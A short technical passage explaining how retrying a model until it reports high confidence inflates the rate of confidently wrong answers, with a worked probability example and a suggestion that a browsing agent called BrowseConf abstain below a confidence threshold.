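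Retrying until the model is confident can produce more wrong answers. Suppose a model doesn't know a fact but reports high confidence in a wrong answer on 10% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, a system that retries up to ten times and stops at the first confident answer releases a wrong answer 65% of the time, compared with 10% for a single attempt. This is the same error as checking an ordinary confidence interval after every sample. An operator who chose the confidence threshold using single attempts has to choose it again using the whole procedure, including retries.

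BrowseConf prompts its agent to assume that every question has an answer, and after ten attempts it returns the answer with the highest confidence. It could instead treat failed retries as a reason to abstain. Declining to answer whenever the highest confidence is below 70% would probably remove many wrong answers and very few right ones.
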